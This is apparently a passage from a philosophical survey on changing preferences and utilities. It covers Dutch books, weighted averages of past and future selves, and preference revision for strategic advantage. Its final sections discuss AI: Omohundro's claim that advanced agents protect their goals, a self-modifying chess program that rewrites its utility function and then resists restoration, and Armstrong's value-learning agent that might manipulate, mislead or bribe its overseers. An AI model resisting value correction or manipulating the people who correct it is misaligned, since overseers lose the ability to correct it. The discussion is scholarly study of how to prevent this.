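The candidates must share a scale before they can be averaged. Effie's second candidate gives soldiering 1 and civilian life 5. If we double these numbers to 2 and 10, the function represents the same preferences, but soldiering now averages 5.5 and civilian life 7.5, so she should stay a civilian. If we halve the original numbers instead, the averages are 4.75 and 3.75, and she should enlist. The doctor's two views agree about three outcomes, which gives them a natural common scale, but Effie's two candidates agree only about civilian life, which doesn't fix the size of a unit. Candidates that make some outcome infinitely valuable, or rank it above all others, are even harder to average.

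There must also be evidence about value. The doctor's figures of 90% and 40% assume that her colleague's judgment tends to follow the truth about how much discomfort matters. Bradley and List suppose that all facts are independent of all values. If so, the colleague's verdict could not change the doctor's credences about value, because the verdict is a fact. Pettigrew needs only the candidates to be independent of the states that matter to the decision. The doctor can meet that condition, since the infection is not evidence about the moral weight of discomfort.

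How far she should move depends on how reliable her source is. Pettigrew borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people reason about a series of factual claims. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right, and nobody can predict who will be the odd one out. Each person is therefore 90% confident in their conclusion. If one of them asks a random colleague, that confidence should fall to 50% if the colleague disagrees and rise to 100% if the colleague agrees. Their track record justifies these numbers, but it is hard to see how anyone could compile a similar record for judgments about value. The doctor would have a better basis for moving if she were trying to follow an unconscious patient's own priorities, because what relatives say about those is ordinary evidence.

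Some changes of value don't look like learning. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit 10% of his future pension to charity. He favours this now, but knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If his utilities are his expectations of the correct utilities, he already knows which way his credences about them will move, and he couldn't know this if he expected to update by conditionalization. One could call his later credences irrational, like those of someone who expects a drug to convince him that he is floating in outer space. On that view, he should ignore them and commit the money now.

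That answer is less convincing for his partner, Franklin, who prefers health charities to educational ones and expects this order to reverse. Franklin thinks both preferences are reasonable and that he will move from one to the other without being irrational. But he doesn't expect to discover anything that favours education. Anyone who insists that Franklin is revising a belief about value has to allow beliefs to drift between permissible positions without new evidence. It seems simpler to say that his tastes will change.

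### Is there one true utility function?

Pettigrew discusses value uncertainty as part of a stronger view, which he associates with Ralph Wedgwood. On this view, there is one objectively correct utility function, and each person's utilities are their expectations of it. If so, someone who once longed to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics has changed her mind about which life is objectively better.

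Pettigrew objects that this view requires far too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But the view also requires facts about whether physics is better than music, self-direction is better than conformity, and health matters more than education. It also requires facts about how much better, because an expectation depends on the sizes of the differences in value as well as their order. An objectivist could accept a range of equally correct functions, but then the agent's utilities would no longer be expectations of a single correct one.

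This objection is strong against the claim that all utilities are beliefs about objective value, but weaker against using value uncertainty for particular questions. The doctor can reasonably think there is a fact about how much her patient's discomfort matters, even if there is none about whether she should have been a musician.

Pettigrew also argues that credences and utilities have different purposes. Suppose the members of a group share the same utilities but have different credences. A leader who listens to everyone, updates her credences and acts on the updated credences treats nobody unfairly, because they were all trying to find the truth. If the members have different utilities and no utility function is correct, a leader who acts on her own utilities gives the other members' values no weight. Pettigrew thinks the same holds between a person's past, present and future selves.

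He therefore proposes that we take a weighted average of these selves' utilities. The arithmetic can be the same as for value uncertainty, but the weights are not credences. If Fernando gives his retired self's utilities a weight of 0.4, he isn't 40% confident that his retired self will be right about charity, and he can't use conditionalization to revise the weight.

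## Whether changing utilities exposes an agent to sure loss

Fernando expects to stop preferring charity over his children, and he doesn't expect to learn anything that would justify the switch. If his later preference isn't a mistaken belief about value, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. One suggestion, modelled on a well-known argument about beliefs, is that a shrewd trader could take money from anyone whose preferences change like this and give nothing in return.

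### Three bets against a doctor

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. It is diachronic if the bets come at different times. David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book against people who update their credences by some rule other than conditionalization. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives an example with three bets, which we can apply to the doctor and a new patient.

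She has credence 0.5 that this patient will test positive, and credence 0.75 that the patient is infected given a positive result. Conditionalization would take her to 0.75 after a positive result, but she will in fact go only to 0.65. A bookie who knows this offers her these bets:

| | Positive, infected | Positive, healthy | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, before the test | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
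| Bet 2, before the test | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, only after a positive result | −$35 | +$65 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Before the test, Bets 1 and 2 look fair to her. After a positive result Bet 3 looks fair too, because 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0. If the bookie adds a cent each time, she accepts everything and loses almost $5 whatever happens. With a credence of 0.75 she would have refused Bet 3, which would then have an expected value of −$10. (McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, argue that Lewis's result relies on a hidden assumption, and that some apparent violations of conditionalization may escape the bookie.)

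The argument also assumes that a dollar keeps its value to her. Suppose she conditionalizes, but the positive result makes a dollar worth only 62% as much to her if the patient is infected as if the patient is healthy. Bet 3 then has an expected utility of about 0.75 × (−35) × 0.62 + 0.25 × 65, which is roughly zero. With a small bonus she accepts it and loses the same $5, although she updated her beliefs perfectly. But a doctor who responds to the test by updating her utilities instead of her beliefs would refuse Bet 3, just as a conditionalizer with fixed utilities would. The bookie can exploit a bad combination of credences and utilities, and we can blame the credences only if we hold the utilities fixed.

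### The theatre tickets

An agent should therefore be able to lose money by changing their values, even if their beliefs stay the same. Pettigrew gives an example in which a man's friend has spare tickets to two musicals on the same evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning the man prefers *Hamilton*. He could have the *In the Heights* ticket for free, but he pays the friend, say, £5 for *Hamilton* instead. By the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights*, and pays another £5 to swap. He ends up £10 poorer, with the ticket he could have had for free.

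We can turn this into an argument against changing utilities:

1. Anyone whose preferences change is exploitable, meaning liable to accept a series of trades that together leave them worse off for certain.
2. Anyone who is exploitable is irrational.
3. So anyone whose preferences change is irrational.

Pettigrew found the second premise in an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed against certain ways of discounting one's own future. If both premises were true, they would rule out even small revisions. For example, they would rule out the doctor's change of one utility from 90 to 92, because it reversed her ranking of treating and not treating.

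The first premise needs a qualification. Arntzenius points out in *No Regrets* (2007) that someone can prefer bananas today, know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow, and already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. Her tastes change, but her preference about what to eat on a given day stays the same, so nobody can charge her for switching. The woman who loved loud parties at twenty may likewise have already wanted quiet evenings for herself when she reached forty. Fernando can be exploited because he now wants his pension payments to go to charity but will later want the same payments to go to his children.

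### Whether exploitable people are irrational

Pettigrew accepts that changing preferences are exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. Exploiting the man with the tickets takes a very specific pair of offers, which he has no reason to expect. He will lose money if they come, but people also lose money on reasonable bets, and Pettigrew asks why this loss is any worse.

Pettigrew argues that no other preferences would have served the man better in every case. A steady preference for *In the Heights* would have saved him £10 here, but if he had been unable to swap later, he would have been left with a show worse by his actual morning preferences. With a steady preference for *Hamilton*, he would have ended up with a show worse by his afternoon preferences.

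Incoherent credences can be excused in the same way, because no alternative credences do better in every decision. Pettigrew imagines being 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. With these credences he would pay £9 for a bet that wins £10 if Andi is under five feet, and sell for £4 a bet that costs him £10 if Andi is under six feet. Together the bets lose him £15 if Andi is between five and six feet tall, and £5 otherwise. But if he had been only 70% confident that Andi is under five feet, he would have turned down the £9 bet, which makes a profit of £1 if Andi is under five feet.

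They can do better on average, however, as Pettigrew explains using work by Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein. To see how, suppose someone offers to sell him each £10 bet at a random price between £0 and £10, with every price equally likely. He buys a bet whenever it costs less than his credence says it is worth. We can compare his average profit with that of someone who is 65% confident of both claims:

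| Credences | Under 5 feet | 5 to 6 feet | Over 6 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | £8.15 | −£0.85 | −£4.85 |
| 65% and 65% | £8.78 | £2.28 | −£4.23 |

The coherent credences do better on average however tall Andi is. Pettigrew thinks this is a good reason to have coherent credences, but he sees no parallel argument against changing preferences. In the table, a pound has the same value throughout, but to score the man's choices of theatre ticket, we would have to use either his morning utilities or his afternoon utilities, which favour different choices.

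This seems a little too quick, because a policy can be bad by both sets of utilities. Suppose that every morning the man can make a trade that gains him 1 point by his morning utilities and loses him 10 by his afternoon ones, and that every afternoon he can make the opposite trade. If he always acts on his current utilities, he makes both trades and ends each day 9 points down by either set. If he always acted on the average of the two, he would refuse both. Someone who expects many conflicts like this has a reason to want a fixed compromise. But that doesn't make his afternoon preference irrational, since taking the afternoon trade is still best by his afternoon utilities.

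Defenders of Dutch book arguments often say that the lost money only reveals an inconsistency, and that the inconsistency makes the person irrational. Pettigrew replies that this doesn't help with changing preferences. It was already clear without the friend's offers that the man's morning and afternoon preferences conflict, and the offers don't settle whether it is irrational to have conflicting preferences at different times.

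### Seeing the change coming

The man might have avoided the loss by thinking ahead. Suppose that in the morning he values *Hamilton* at £10 more than *In the Heights*. If he buys the *Hamilton* ticket for £5 and keeps it, he is £5 better off than with the free ticket. If he buys it and swaps, he is £10 worse off. He should buy it only if the chance that he will swap is below one in three. If he is certain to swap, he should take the free *In the Heights* ticket, and the friend makes no money.

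Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, makes this objection to a Dutch book argument for Reflection, a principle about beliefs defended by Goldstein and van Fraassen. According to Reflection, your credence in a proposition should be r, given that you will later have credence r in it. Maher's counterexample is someone who is sure that after ten drinks she couldn't drive safely but would think she could.

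Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will have ten drinks tonight. A bookie offers her a bet that wins 2 if she drinks and can't drive safely, loses 2 if she drinks and can, and loses 1 if she stays sober. If she drinks, he will offer a second bet that wins 1 if she can drive safely and loses 3 if she can't. Together, the two bets always lose 1. On its own, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.5. But while sober, she can foresee that she would accept the second, so she should refuse the first. Maher compares this to refusing an even bet because the winnings are taxable.

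If she is unsure whether the second offer will come, she may take the first bet and lose. But she was then only risking a loss, and it can be rational to take a risk for a reward. The bookie could make her lose whenever he liked, but Maher answers that a neighbour could shoot anyone who walks past his house, and this doesn't make it irrational to go for a walk.

Maher also shows that Reflection, if it were a requirement, would recommend a choice with an expected loss. In his example, a free, harmless drug will make you certain how a coin will land, with equal chances of making you certain of heads or of tails. You can then bet on the coin, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. According to Reflection, you should trust your future certainty and take the drug. But you would only be guessing, with an expected loss of 50 cents. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that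 such counterexamples also cast doubt on Lewis's argument for conditionalization, and rejects a test that Rachael Briggs proposed for telling good diachronic Dutch books from bad ones.

Foresight does not always help, though. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who knows that his liberal ideals will fade. In a variation that Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, describes, he gives money to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative ones in old age, and the two donations cancel out. Suppose each donation does 10 points of good by the lights of whoever makes it, does 10 points of harm by the lights of his other self, and costs 4 points in money:

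| | Value by his young utilities | Value by his old utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both donate | −8 | −8 |
| Only the young man donates | 6 | −14 |
| Only the old man donates | −14 | 6 |
| Neither donates | 0 | 0 |

The young man does better by donating, no matter what he will do later, and the old man does better by donating, no matter what he did before. Yet both would prefer that neither had donated. The man with the tickets could escape by refusing the first offer, because that made the second one pointless, but the nobleman will have the chance to donate in old age no matter what he does now. His situation is also not contrived, so Pettigrew's point that exploitation requires a peculiar pair of offers has less force here.

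The nobleman would do better if he could bind himself. He would sign away his later right to donate and then donate now, for a score of 6. The man with the tickets would also do better, by his morning preferences, if he could ask his friend to refuse any swap. In both cases, binding satisfies the earlier self's preferences by frustrating the later self's.

Someone whose change of mind comes as a surprise can't plan for it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes a game show with a beach holiday in one box and a skiing holiday in the other. The contestant prefers the beach, so she adds a $50 voucher to that box. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. She would have had the $50 as well if she had added the voucher to the skiing box. Yet each choice was reasonable when she made it, as long as she had thought she was at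 least as likely as not to still prefer the beach.

Most people would still find her behaviour foolish. Doody contrasts this case with one in which she doesn't know which box holds which prize, puts the voucher in the box with a five in six chance of holding her favourite, and is unlucky. She loses the voucher in the same way, but she doesn't seem foolish. Doody attributes the difference to our wanting to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. The fickle contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday and the $50, but the unlucky one had no way to hide her bad luck. If that is right, our sense that the fickle contestant acted irrationally isn't good evidence for a rule against changing one's mind.

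### Matching expected future desires

Arntzenius thinks foreseeable changes are worrying even if nobody profits from them. He proposes a principle called Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Here Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to the agent now, and E₁(Des₂(X)) is how desirable she now expects X to be to her later, averaged over the possibilities. Because the zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary, he requires only that some choice of scales makes the equation true at all times. The doctor who consulted her colleague satisfied this requirement, since she expected no change on average, but Fernando violates it.

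In Arntzenius's example, a customer will get orange juice the day after tomorrow unless she changes her order. Today she would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee, and she knows that tomorrow she would pay 10 cents to switch back. He concedes that she can avoid losing the 20 cents by not switching today. But he points out that a careful person with circular preferences can also avoid a loss by refusing the first in a series of bad trades, and that circular preferences still seem irrational.

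The comparison is not very persuasive. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option among the three at any one time, whereas the customer always has a consistent ranking. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, that conditionalizing on evidence should never by itself lead to a violation of Desire Reflection. He supports it by imagining a friend who has your utilities and your initial credences but more information. You should take this friend's advice, so you should also trust your better-informed future self. The argument works because the friend shares your utilities. If the friend had come to care about different things, you would not have this reason to listen, so the weaker principle doesn't count against changing one's utilities.

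### Rationality at a single time

The nobleman's two donations have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both prefer that neither betrays than that both do. Hedden says diachronic Dutch books have the same structure, with a person's earlier and later selves as the prisoners. Two prisoners can predictably end up with a result that both dislike without either being irrational. So anyone who infers irrationality from a diachronic Dutch book has assumed that this isn't also true of one person's selves, and Hedden thinks that assumption begs the question.

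One might object that people care about their later selves, while the prisoners don't care about each other. Hedden replies that in the Dutch book the two selves have the same interests but lose money because they disagree about how to promote them. When utilities change, the selves also have different aims, so they resemble the two prisoners even more closely.

Hedden's wider view, time-slice rationality, is that the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't depend directly on those you have at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should count for no more than your beliefs about other people's. He supports it partly with the example of a machine that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can tell from each duplicate's evidence what she ought to believe, without settling whether she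 is the original woman, but conditionalization applies to her only if she is. Hedden therefore rejects it as a requirement. The accuracy arguments are less vulnerable, since they evaluate a plan that someone makes at a single time. Lenman reports that Hedden also rejects the corresponding rule for values, that preferences among completely specified possibilities must never change.

Hedden argues that arbitrary changes of mind can be irrational even without such rules. He imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who accepts one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, with no new evidence. Hedden argues that any body of evidence supports only one set of credences, so Frank's must have been wrong for at least part of the day. *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015) tentatively defends a similar claim about preferences, on the grounds that we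 ought to prefer A to B exactly when we believe that A is better.

This nearly restores the ban on changing utilities. If only one set of basic preferences is rational, anyone who changes theirs must have been irrational before or after the change. According to Lenman, Hedden reasons that basic truths about value don't depend on experience, and that an ideally rational agent would be certain of them. Lenman calls this "breathtakingly quick" and doubts that there are many interesting truths about value independent of human nature. Pettigrew's objection to a single correct utility function also applies. But if we drop the claim that only one set of basic preferences is rational and keep the rest of Hedden's view, a man can prefer *Hamilton* at ten, *In the Heights* at noon and *Hamilton* again at two without being irrational at any point.

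Some philosophers think Hedden is wrong to do without requirements that extend over time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that such requirements apply to processes, and that Hedden's arguments fail against requirements of this kind. The paper is about beliefs, but the idea seems promising for preferences too. It would let us criticize a man whose preference changed because a salesman wore him down, but not one who changed his mind after a night's sleep, as in Spohn's examples, even though a trader could make the same profit from either.

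## Whether an agent should choose to change its own utilities

So far, people have mostly noticed that their preferences had changed or foreseen that they would. An agent may also be able to change its preferences on purpose. For example, a person could take a drug or seek out different company, and a computer program could rewrite its own code. According to one well-known argument, a rational agent will almost always decline to change its own preferences.

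### Why an agent would keep its goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a story that *Preference stability* retells. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to murder people. Gandhi knows that if he takes it, he will commit murders. He refuses because he now thinks that would be bad, even though he would be glad of the murders afterwards.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. An agent judges every act by its present utilities, including the act of changing them. Such a change would usually lead it to do less for its present goals, because it would then pursue the new ones. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's own site, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made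 to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The robot would resist even without any special attachment to its own character, as long as it wanted to play chess and could predict what it would do after the change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds. At each step, their agent picks an act and also the utility function it will use at the next step. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future by its current utility function and foresees how a modification would affect what it does. For agents of this kind, they prove that every optimal plan avoids any modification that matters. (The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster.)

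Their example of failure is a program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each move in a chess game. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten moves remain. If the program keeps trying to win, it will earn 6 points of reward. If it types the command, it will stop caring about chess and earn only 1 point, but its new utility function will give it a score of 10. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

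| How the program evaluates the future | Keep the old utilities | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| By its current utilities, foreseeing the effect on its play | 6 | 1 |
| By whatever utilities it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its current utilities, ignoring the effect on its play | 6 | 6 |

Only the program in the top row is safe. The one in the middle row types the command, and then has a reason to stop anyone from restoring its old utilities. The one in the bottom row expects to play just as well after typing the command, so it is indifferent and might type it for no reason.

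The proof relies on the assumption that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on which utility function it has chosen. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and it is reasonable for a program whose internal workings are hidden from others. But people often respond to one another's motives, and then an agent can have reason to change its own utilities.

### Getting what you want by wanting something else

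In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1993) discusses situations in which "To get what you want, you must change what you want." He proposes that a person's preferences are rational only if no other preferences would be more likely to bring about what the person now wants.

Suppose a boy has no marbles and wants as many as possible. A girl with plenty is tired of guarding hers. She offers him five if he comes to want exactly five, because he would then pass up chances to steal more. If he keeps wanting as many as possible, he will get none. Five marbles are better than none by his present preferences, so MacIntosh says he should come to want exactly five. He will also be content when he gets them.

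In a second version, she will give him five marbles only if he comes to hate marbles, and will then force them on him. He'll wish he had none. MacIntosh says he should still change his preferences, because when he makes the choice he prefers five marbles to none.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same form. You will receive a million dollars tonight if you intend by then to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you feel sick for a while. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. But tomorrow you will already have the money and no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so it seems you can't form the intention. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) answers that you should come to prefer drinking the poison.

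Suppose the money is worth 1,000 to you and the nausea −10. The best outcome would be to take the money and not drink, but you can't get the money if you know you won't drink. If you change your preference so that you want to drink, you will get the money and then drink, which is worth 990 by your original utilities. If you don't change, you get nothing. MacIntosh adds that you should change as little as possible. You only need to prefer taking this drink, not to like nausea in general.

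He applies the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. A leader wants as little harm as possible. Retaliating after an attack would only add to the harm, so she wouldn't do it. The enemy knows this and will attack. On figures based on MacIntosh's, the attack would cause 50 units of harm and retaliation another 50. If the leader keeps her preferences, the expected harm is 50. If she comes to prefer retaliating after an attack, and this cuts the chance of an attack to 1%, the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The change would be worthwhile if it brought that chance below one half.

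MacIntosh argues that she should keep the new preference even if an attack comes and it has failed in its purpose. She adopted it as a means to less harm, but it is a preference for retaliation for its own sake. By her new preferences she should retaliate, and giving them up would make retaliation less likely, so they pass his test. He thinks, though, that she should come to prefer retaliation only against attackers she could have deterred. Some attackers may be committed to attacking no matter what she prefers, and she has no reason to become someone who would retaliate against them.

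### The same test with opposite results

Gandhi and the leader both ask which preferences would best serve what they care about now. They get different answers because a change of preferences can affect the world in two ways, through what the agent goes on to do and through how others respond to the agent's new motives. Nobody else responds to Gandhi's pill, so its only effect is the murders he would commit. The leader's new preference adds 0.5 units of expected harm, because there is a 1% chance that she will retaliate and cause 50 units. But it prevents an expected 49.5 units by making the enemy 99 percentage points less likely to attack.

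We could alter Gandhi's story to get the leader's result. Suppose a kidnapper will kill a hundred hostages unless Gandhi takes the pill, and guards will stop Gandhi after one murder. If he cares only about how many people die, he should take it. This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' result because their assumption rules out a kidnapper who can tell which utilities Gandhi has.

Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. Self-Aware Systems mentions a very poor system that might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that might accept new goals that kept some of its old ones, if the alternative was destruction. Both cases are much like the girl's offer of marbles. So the argument for preserving goals shows only that rational agents keep their utilities unless someone rewards a change by enough to make up for what their later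 selves will do.

### What the objectors assume

One objection to MacIntosh is that a preference can be satisfied only while someone still has it. If so, the boy who comes to hate marbles hasn't satisfied his desire for them, because the desire is gone by the time they arrive. MacIntosh replies that this would make it irrational to buy life insurance for the sake of one's family. The buyer wants them to be secure after her death, when she will have no preferences. If that is sensible to want, then a preference can be satisfied after the person no longer has it.

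This seems right about life insurance, but MacIntosh concedes that some people want to have a thing while still wanting it, and that they can't satisfy this preference by giving up the desire. Many ordinary desires are like this. If the boy wants marbles so that he can enjoy playing with them, five marbles that he hates are no use to him. The second offer is tempting only if he cares about having marbles, not about enjoying them. The deterrence case doesn't have this weakness, because the leader wants people to be unharmed whether or not she still cares about them.

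Another objection is that a person just is her current preferences, so changing them would end her existence. The boy would then have no marbles, because he would no longer exist. MacIntosh answers that people can change, and that they survive changes they make for reasons. If Christ acquired the values of the film character Dr. Strangelove to deter an attack, he would still be Christ, but he might not be if someone had wiped and reconditioned his brain. The objection also implies, implausibly, that every change of character is a kind of death.

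Kavka's own objection is more serious. He agreed that it might be rational to arrange a change in one's preferences, perhaps by something like psychological surgery. But he thought that a rational agent couldn't adopt a new preference just because having it would be advantageous, and that the result would be a kind of corruption. Beliefs raise a similar problem. If someone offers you money to believe that the moon is hollow, you may have a reason to get yourself hypnotized, but the offer isn't evidence that it is. MacIntosh accepts that a belief acquired for money would be irrational, but says that preferences are different because no standard comparable to evidence applies to our most basic ones.

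That reply depends on what utilities are. If they are beliefs about what is good, then preferring retaliation because the preference is useful looks very much like believing in a hollow moon for money. If they are only tastes, it is harder to say what rule the leader has broken. But she may not need to settle this. MacIntosh's fallback is for her to change her preferences with a pill or conditioning, and to include the disutility of doing so in the calculation. This is enough to show that she should change her preferences if she can, even if it leaves open whether the resulting preference is rational.

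MacIntosh also concedes that human psychology may not allow such changes. Someone who knows that she can't bring herself to prefer the poison shouldn't agree to buy a house with the million dollars. And his argument gives someone who cares most about keeping her present values no reason to change them. If Gandhi cares more about never becoming a murderer than about saving any number of lives, he will refuse the kidnapper as well.

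### When a choice changes one's values as a side effect

People rarely change their values as a means to something else. More often, their values change because they have a child or take a job. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some such experiences transformative, and Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* explains the two senses in which she uses the term. An epistemically transformative experience lets you learn what something is like when you could not have learned it any other way. A personally transformative experience changes what you value. Becoming a parent may be transformative in both senses.

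Pettigrew has never eaten Vegemite, so he doesn't know how much he would like it. Paul argues that he therefore can't work out the expected utility of a bet that might win him a slice of Vegemite toast. Pettigrew replies by treating his utility as one more fact about the world that he is uncertain of. If 70% of people like him enjoy Vegemite and would value the toast at 10, and the other 30% would value it at −6, he can give the toast an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−6) = 5.2.

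Paul objects that a major decision based on such figures wouldn't be authentic, because the person would be relying on other people's experiences rather than her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he uses the survey only to find out about himself. If he learned that the people surveyed differed from him in all their other tastes, he would stop relying on it. That seems a good answer, since someone can ask friends what parenthood is like and still make the decision herself.

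Better information wouldn't solve the other problem. Suppose Pettigrew knows that he now values time with friends above time with family, and that adopting a child would reverse this. By his present utilities he shouldn't adopt, but if he did, he would later be glad of it. His answer is the weighted average that came up in Fernando's case, which combines the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves:

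U(outcome) = w₁ × u_past(outcome) + w₂ × u_present(outcome) + w₃ × u_future(outcome)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Pettigrew averages only the utilities. He thinks a person can use her present credences as they are, since they already take account of what she knew in the past and what she expects to learn.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values better because it leaves a little more room for self-direction. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her well. Suppose police work is worth 4 to her now and 8 to her later self, and conservation work is worth 6 to both. If she gives her present self a weight of w and her later self a weight of 1 − w, police work scores 4w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 4w. This is more than conservation work's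 6 only if w is below one half.

Her past can change the result. Suppose she gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to her past, present and later selves, and that her past self valued police work at 3 and conservation at 6. Police work then scores 0.6 + 1.2 + 4 = 5.8, and she should choose conservation. If she ignored her past self and kept the other two weights in the same ratio, police work would score 6.5.

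The rule scores each option by the selves an agent would have if she chose it. Suppose Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She would regret either choice, but she can still use the rule to make a reasoned one. Suppose the novel is worth 8 by her present standards and 3 by the higher ones, and not writing is worth 5 by either. If w is the weight of her present self, writing scores 8w + 3(1 − w), which is more than 5 when w is above 0.4.

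### Objections to the weighted average

MacIntosh denies that people must take account of preferences they don't have yet. He imagines wanting to spend all his money on movies now, while knowing that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. He argues that he can't act on both preferences, because he would have to prefer each option to the other. A weighted average avoids that problem, since it always produces a consistent ranking. But he also asks why he should care now about later getting something he doesn't yet care about. Anyone persuaded by this objection can give the present self a weight of 1, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill.

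Giving future selves more weight is also risky, because an agent can make its future self easy to please. If the chess program typed the command, the outcome would score 1 by its present utilities and 10 by its later ones. If it didn't, the outcome would score 6 by both. The program would therefore type the command if it gave its present utilities a weight below 4/9. Pettigrew discusses a human case in which a choice also changes the agent's later utilities. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives a child now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she'd prefer having it to having any other. It would be strange to count that later preference as a strong reason not to wait.

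To deal with such cases, Pettigrew's reply to Paul considers giving a future self less weight the further its values are from one's present ones. This would let a left-wing voter largely ignore the opinions of the right-winger she might become, and it would help explain why Gandhi can disregard a murderer's wishes. But it would also mean that someone who doesn't now value family life gives little weight to the parent he would become if he adopted. Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if the person decides against adopting for that reason. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes of value deserve respect, and the formula doesn't settle that.

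Another problem is that the selves' utilities, like Effie's two candidate utility functions, have to share a scale before they can be averaged. Doubling both of the later Aneri's utilities would give police work the higher weighted average whenever her present self's weight is below two thirds, rather than below one half. Pettigrew accepts that the method needs comparisons between selves, and he defends them.

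Less obviously, the result can depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It is either a biopic, which Maura would value at 3 and Noni at −5, or a political drama, which Maura would value at −5 and Noni at 3. Staying at home is worth 0. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. If we average these values, they should go. But if we first average their utilities for each kind of film, we get (3 − 5)/2 = −1 for both kinds, and they should stay at home.

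The same thing could happen to one person whose tastes and beliefs had both changed. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the possibilities in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves cares about. Here the possibilities would be seeing a biopic, seeing a drama, and staying at home. This rule is reasonable, since Maura and Noni agreed about the film only because they disagreed about what kind of film it was. But it is hard for someone like Aneri to follow. She has to know every detail that her later self might care about, as well as what that self will prefer.

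### Agents whose values other people will update

Programmers, rather than the agent itself, may want to correct its values while it is working, and the argument for preserving goals suggests that the agent will resist. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, asks how to design an agent that neither resists such corrections nor manipulates them. He starts with an agent that is uncertain about its values and learns from what people tell it.

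His example, "Cake or Death", is named after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. The agent has credence 0.5 that only baking cakes is valuable and credence 0.5 that only killing people is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths depending on the answer, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask.

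But it is easy to design the agent badly. If it judges its later acts by its present, evenly divided values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, even after it has learned which is right. Asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from choosing three deaths without asking, so the agent prefers not to ask. It refuses an answer as Gandhi refuses the pill, although the answer was supposed to be evidence about what its values should be.

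An agent without this flaw can still avoid questions. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its credence stays at 0.5 until someone says so. If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't, it can cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to hear the same answer. Armstrong suggests that such an agent might question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or offer bribes.

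His first remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics:

E(P(u is correct given h and a)) = P(u is correct given h)

Here u is any utility function the agent considers, a is any act it could perform and h is any fact. The left side is the credence in u that the agent expects to have after doing a, if h is true. If the equation holds, nothing the agent does can change its credence in u on average. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must therefore already be certain that cake is right, and it gains nothing by not asking. The condition resembles Arntzenius's Desire Reflection, but it applies to every act the agent could choose.

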